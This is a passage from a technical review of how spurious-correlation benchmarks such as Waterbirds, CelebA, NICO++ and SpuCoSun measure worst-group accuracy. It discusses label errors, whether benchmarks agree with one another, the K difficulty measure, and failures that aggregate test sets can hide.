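meval compares each group with the group that differs on every attribute, to limit the number of tests. If a user defined groups by label and background, meval would compare waterbirds on land with landbirds on water. Both groups are bias-conflicting, so the test might show no difference even if the model relied heavily on the background. A better use of the toolbox is to compare accuracy between the two backgrounds, separately for waterbirds and landbirds.

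### Errors in the Waterbirds labels

All these calculations assume that the test labels are correct. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some background photographs in Waterbirds already contained birds, so a picture labelled "landbird" might also show a waterbird. They also found landbirds mislabelled as "waterbird" because of similar species names. They manually removed the images with birds in the background and corrected the wrong labels, but do not say how many images either problem affected.

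The second error probably arose from a text search for "tern". *Just Train Twice* (2021), the paper that introduced JTT, includes "tern" in its list of bird names that define a waterbird, and the same letters occur in "Eastern" and "Western". *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a new test built from the same bird photographs and lists the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although all three are landbirds.

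If these three species are the only ones affected, the error would cover about 177 images, or 1.5% of the dataset. CUB, the source of the bird photographs, has 11,788 images of 200 species according to *AIM* (2025), or about 59 per species. About 87 of the affected images would be in the test set, all labelled as waterbirds, with around 43 on land backgrounds.

That is almost 7% of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land. A model that recognized every bird correctly would score about 93% on this group, close to the 93.1% WGA that *ProME* and *HSFM* report. A model can score higher by learning the wrong labels, since the training set has about 72 images of the same species. Small gains above 93% may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles either the background or real waterbirds. If a model ignores the background, the error should affect its accuracy on land and water about equally,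 so the gap between waterbirds on land and on water is less sensitive to the error than WGA is.

The effect of the corrections on published scores is harder to determine. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report that ERM's WGA rose to 80.8%, from the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. But they compared a new training run on corrected data, with some images removed, to an old run on the original data. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with the original labels, so differences in training alone can produce a gain this large. Scoring the same trained networks against both sets of test labels would isolate the effect of the test errors. On the corrected data, group DRO reached 89.3%, still 8.5 points above ERM.

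Other label errors probably matter less for WGA. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an error rate of about 4% for the species labels in CUB, but confusing two kinds of gull does not change the Waterbirds label. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) shows backgrounds labelled as water that are mostly vegetation or sand. A waterbird on such a background counts as bias-aligned, although the visible scene suggests land.

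Unlike sampling error, systematic label errors do not shrink as the test set grows, and they can change which method scores higher. In an example from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, the image network NASNet beats ResNet-18 on the original test labels but loses to it on corrected ones. In 2025, Hill and colleagues acknowledged the label errors in Waterbirds but used the standard labels, which keeps their scores comparable with earlier work.

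## Whether different benchmarks agree

If worst-group accuracy measures how well a correction removes spurious correlations, benchmarks that pose similar problems should rank corrections in a similar order. This agreement is called convergent validity. Agreement alone would not prove that the corrections reduce reliance on spurious correlations, because the same side effect can raise scores on two benchmarks. For example, CelebA and CheXpert both have classes of unequal size, so a better-placed decision threshold would raise a method's score on both.

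In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) took the worst-group accuracies published in *Change is Hard*, which by their count cover 22 methods, and calculated the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Waterbirds and CelebA agreed only mildly, and the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ was negative. DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on these two benchmarks, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so a lack of variation on one of them does not explain the disagreement.

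Some of it may still be chance, since with 22 methods, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation beyond ±0.42 about one time in 20. The NICO++ scores also seem to depend on very few images. In Bell and colleagues' later runs, three of the worst-group accuracies on NICO++ were 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, or 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45. Averaging the accuracy on a worst group of 15 images over three training runs would produce steps of 1/45, so each of these scores would differ from the next by a single prediction in one run.

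### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training must do worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of ERM's group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of WGA across methods.
- **Convergent validity:** a benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones.

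The first requirement is needed because ERM already does well on some benchmarks, which leaves other methods no failure to correct. For example, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on all seven datasets in DomainBed, a collection of tests on data from new sources.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues argue that a spurious correlation causes more difficulty when the attribute goes with the label more often, when the network can learn the attribute easily, and when the label itself is hard to learn. Mutual information captures only how strongly attribute and label are associated. They therefore train two networks and compare them on the worst test group:

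$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}} \mid X_{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

$X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are that group's inputs and labels. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is an ordinarily trained network, and $M_{\text{RW}}$ is the same network trained with each example weighted by $N/N_g$, so that every group has the same total weight. A high $K$ means the reweighted network gives the correct labels much higher probability than the ordinarily trained one does.

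$K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds, 2.39 for CelebA and −0.15 for MultiNLI. Judging by their size, these values are probably averages per example. If so, and if the logarithms are natural, the reweighted network typically gives the correct label 3.7 times the probability that ERM gives it on Waterbirds, 10.9 times on CelebA and 0.86 times on MultiNLI.

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues plot a benchmark's correlation with each of the others against the difference in $K$ and fit a line. The last column of the table shows how much the correlation falls for each unit of difference.

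| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread of ERM's group accuracies | Spread of methods' WGA | Fall in agreement per unit of $K$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
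| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Two of these datasets were built as checks. Citybirds places the birds from Waterbirds on urban or rural backgrounds. Animals vs. Plants uses photographs from Asia and Europe. Its attribute is the continent, and its group sizes match those of Waterbirds.

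They conclude that ImageNetBG, a set of object photographs without attribute labels, fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. There is no fixed cutoff, and ImageNetBG fails with a spread of 2.16 points, close to the 2.95 points with which MetaShift passes.

The conclusion about MultiNLI is doubtful because its figure must depend on comparisons with image benchmarks, and Bell and colleagues say that $K$ from an image network is not comparable with $K$ from a language network. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the table, and one comparison cannot determine a slope. The high figures for Waterbirds and Citybirds also need some caution, because the two datasets share the same birds and group sizes and would probably agree even if $K$ measured something irrelevant.

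### Whether K also measures class imbalance

In a dataset like Waterbirds, weighting the groups equally also weights the classes equally. If ERM underpredicts a rare class, the reweighted network will give that class's labels higher probability even when neither network uses the attribute. $K$ could therefore be high because of class imbalance.

An ideal classifier shows how large this effect could be. Let $r$ be the size of the rare class divided by that of the common class, and let $o$ be the odds that an image belongs to the rare class when the classes are equally common. For an image from the rare class, the ratio of the two probabilities is

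$$\frac{o/(1+o)}{ro/(1+ro)} = \frac{1+ro}{r(1+o)}$$

Its logarithm is close to zero for an image whose class is obvious and approaches $\log(1/r)$ for an image that looks like the other class. That upper limit is 1.20 for Waterbirds and 1.74 for CelebA. $K$ is above the limit for both datasets, so class imbalance alone would not explain it if the networks' probabilities were accurate. Networks can be overconfident, which could raise $K$ further.

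The limit for CheXpert is about 2.2, well above its $K$ of 1.35. CheXpert's attribute carries almost no information about the label, yet its $K$ is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds. Class imbalance is the most likely reason.

Bell and colleagues checked $K$ by changing the data. $K$ rose when they strengthened the link between attribute and label in Waterbirds and CelebA, and when they added noise to the birds. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. $K$ therefore responds to the spurious correlation, but none of these checks varies class balance alone. Using group DRO instead of the reweighted network gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97, but group DRO also corrects for class size.

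The most relevant check is Animals vs. Plants, which has the same class imbalance as Waterbirds but a $K$ of only 0.22. A simple classifier could not identify the continent from a pretrained network's features, so this attribute was of little use. This suggests that moderate class imbalance has little effect when the classes are easy to distinguish, as the formula predicts. The effect could still be large on CheXpert, where the imbalance is greater and the task is harder. Comparing the group-reweighted network with a class-reweighted one, rather than with ERM, would remove most of this ambiguity.

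The ambiguity matters because Bell and colleagues recommend using $K$ to choose a correction. For a new dataset, they find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$ and use the method that did best there. The chosen method was best or tied for best on five of the eight datasets they tested. But average WGA was about half a point lower than with resampling, the method that did best on average across the valid benchmarks. Most of that loss came from MetaShift, where WGA was 7.7 points lower.

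### When a test set can reveal reliance

Some benchmarks may rank methods differently because relying on a spurious attribute does not lower accuracy on their test data. In domain generalization benchmarks, a model is trained on data from some sources, such as several hospitals, and tested on data from another. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which this change of source reveals reliance on a spurious attribute. An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition, that the correlation must reverse in the test data or the spurious signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

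The worked model shows why. The table gives the overall accuracy, with $c = 1.5$ and a threshold of zero, of a model that ignores the background and one that relies on it.

| Bias-aligned share of test images | Accuracy, $b = 0$ | Accuracy, $b = 1$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| 80% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| 5% | 93.3% | 70.7% |

If the correlation weakens from 95% to 80%, these two models are indistinguishable by overall accuracy. If it weakens only to 90%, the model that relies on the background still has higher overall accuracy. WGA is 93.3% for the first model and 69.1% for the second in every row. This consistency is an advantage over overall accuracy when the attribute is known and labelled.

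*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) reports the same pattern in a simulation with linear regression. One input caused the outcome, and the others were only associated with it. A model using all the inputs did better when the associations stayed the same, but a model using only the cause did better when they reversed.

Overall accuracy on new data has nevertheless influenced how researchers judge the problem. Models that are more accurate on data like the training data are often more accurate on data from a new source too. When researchers transform both accuracies with $\Phi^{-1}$ and plot them against each other, the points lie close to a straight line. This pattern, known as accuracy on the line, seems to suggest that harmful spurious correlations are rare, since a model that relied on one should do better on data like the training data and worse on data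 from the new source.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the problem is the test sets. They found that most leading datasets for domain generalization show accuracy on the line, and conclude that these datasets do not change the spurious correlations enough to test robustness to them. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognizes collapsed lungs by the chest tube doctors insert after diagnosis. Such a model could do well at any hospital whose images mostly show treated patients, yet miss the patients who still need a diagnosis. The researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks without accuracy on the line and looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change correlations naturally.

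However, the pattern does not show whether models rely on a cue. Suppose every model has $b = 1$, but $c$ varies from 1.5 to 2.5. As $c$ increases, accuracy on data with 95% aligned images rises from 97.9% to 99.6%, and accuracy on balanced data rises from 84.3% to 96.6%. These models would show a positive trend although they all use the background equally. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also produce a negative trend.

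### Failures hidden in pooled test sets

A test set can also contain some examples where a cue helps and others where it hurts. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find the second kind without attribute labels. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which test examples each one classifies correctly. OODSelect then searches for a subset of size $S$ on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. It gives each example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and minimizes

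$$\mathrm{corr}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}, \mathrm{acc}_{\text{subset}}) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. The researchers use some models to select the examples and others to measure the correlation, so the result does not depend on the errors of particular models. The table shows the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

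| Test data | All examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

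On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset. It stayed positive for random subsets. For subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples, it was near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The reversal also persisted when the selecting and testing models came from different families of networks, though its strength changed.

The evidence that spurious correlations cause the reversal is less direct. Differences in the models' decision thresholds could also cause it. A subset of clear-cut images with a finding and borderline images without one would favor models that rarely report a finding, whatever features they use. The researchers checked the label mix, and images without a finding made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set. This rules out a subset drawn mainly from one class, but the subset could still combine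 easy images of one class with hard images of the other.

The subset contained more patients with certain pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, and models that improved overall did worse on these patients. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model" for 6% to 75% of new data. The correlations support a weaker claim, that models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on these examples.

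Vision-language models tested without further training did not show the reversal. Their correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not take this as evidence of robustness, because these models had either trained on none of the datasets or possibly seen all of them.

OODSelect's results are relevant to WGA because a labelled group also pools many examples. A correction can raise overall accuracy on images of waterbirds on land while lowering it on some of them, such as those showing a bird in an unusual pose.

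### Slower cues, more classes and more groups

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that group-aware methods do well on Waterbirds and CelebA because the spurious signals in both are simple and change strongly, whereas the changes in DomainBed are subtler and involve more features at once. A method can also have much less room to improve on ERM when the same benchmark has more training data. With 500 training examples on a version of Colored MNIST, ERM was 13 points less accurate than a model trained on grey digits, but with 2,000 examples it was only 3 points less accurate.

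Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, varied how quickly a network could learn the cue. In their SpuCoSun dataset, the label is one of four kinds of scene, and the spurious attribute is a generated object in the scene. For example, the object is sports equipment in 98.5% of the training images of recreational places. The equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version, and can be a basketball, golf ball or tennis ball in the slow version. The images are otherwise identical. The table gives WGA.

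| Method | Groups in training | Slow cue | Fast cue |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | not used | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | inferred | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | inferred | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | inferred | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Group balancing | known | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | known | 65.5% | 64.7% |
| PDE | known | 67.6% | 66.0% |

Methods that infer groups averaged only 0.3 points below those given group labels when the cue was fast, but 6.4 points below when it was slow. The methods that infer groups do so from a network trained with ERM, assuming that it relies almost entirely on the cue early in training. A slower cue lets the network use some core features early on, so they place more minority examples in the majority groups. The exception was EIIL, which did slightly better with the slow cue.

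The four classes are equally large, so these gains, unlike many on CelebA, are unlikely to come from correcting a decision threshold skewed by class imbalance. They could come from the model relying less on the objects or recognizing the scenes better.

Joshi and colleagues also ran eight correction methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, UrbanCars, SpuCoSun and SpuCoAnimals, a dataset of birds and dogs in four classes and eight groups. Their scores independently support the finding that benchmarks disagree. The rank correlation, calculated from the published WGAs, is 0.35 between Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.17 between Waterbirds and the slow version of SpuCoSun, and 0.64 between SpuCoSun and SpuCoAnimals. SPARE ranked first on Waterbirds and seventh on SpuCoSun. With only eight methods, these correlations are imprecise.

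The gap between average and worst-group accuracy was also larger on datasets with more groups. Averaged over the eight corrections, it was 6.9 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on CelebA, which have four groups each. It was 12.7 on UrbanCars and 13.0 on SpuCoAnimals, which have eight groups each, and 15.1 on SpuCoSun, which has 16. Joshi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that suit every minority group.

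Part of the difference between benchmarks may be statistical, because the lowest measured score tends to fall as the number of groups rises. SpuCoSun has 16 groups with about 250 test images each. If every group had a true accuracy of 75%, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 70%. The datasets also differ in their images and in how the networks were pretrained. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot vary the number of groups or classes while keeping everything else fixed.

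All these datasets test reliance on cues that someone specified in advance. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) instead examines errors that large vision-language models make because of spurious correlations in more general settings. The best model it tested reached only 37.9% accuracy.
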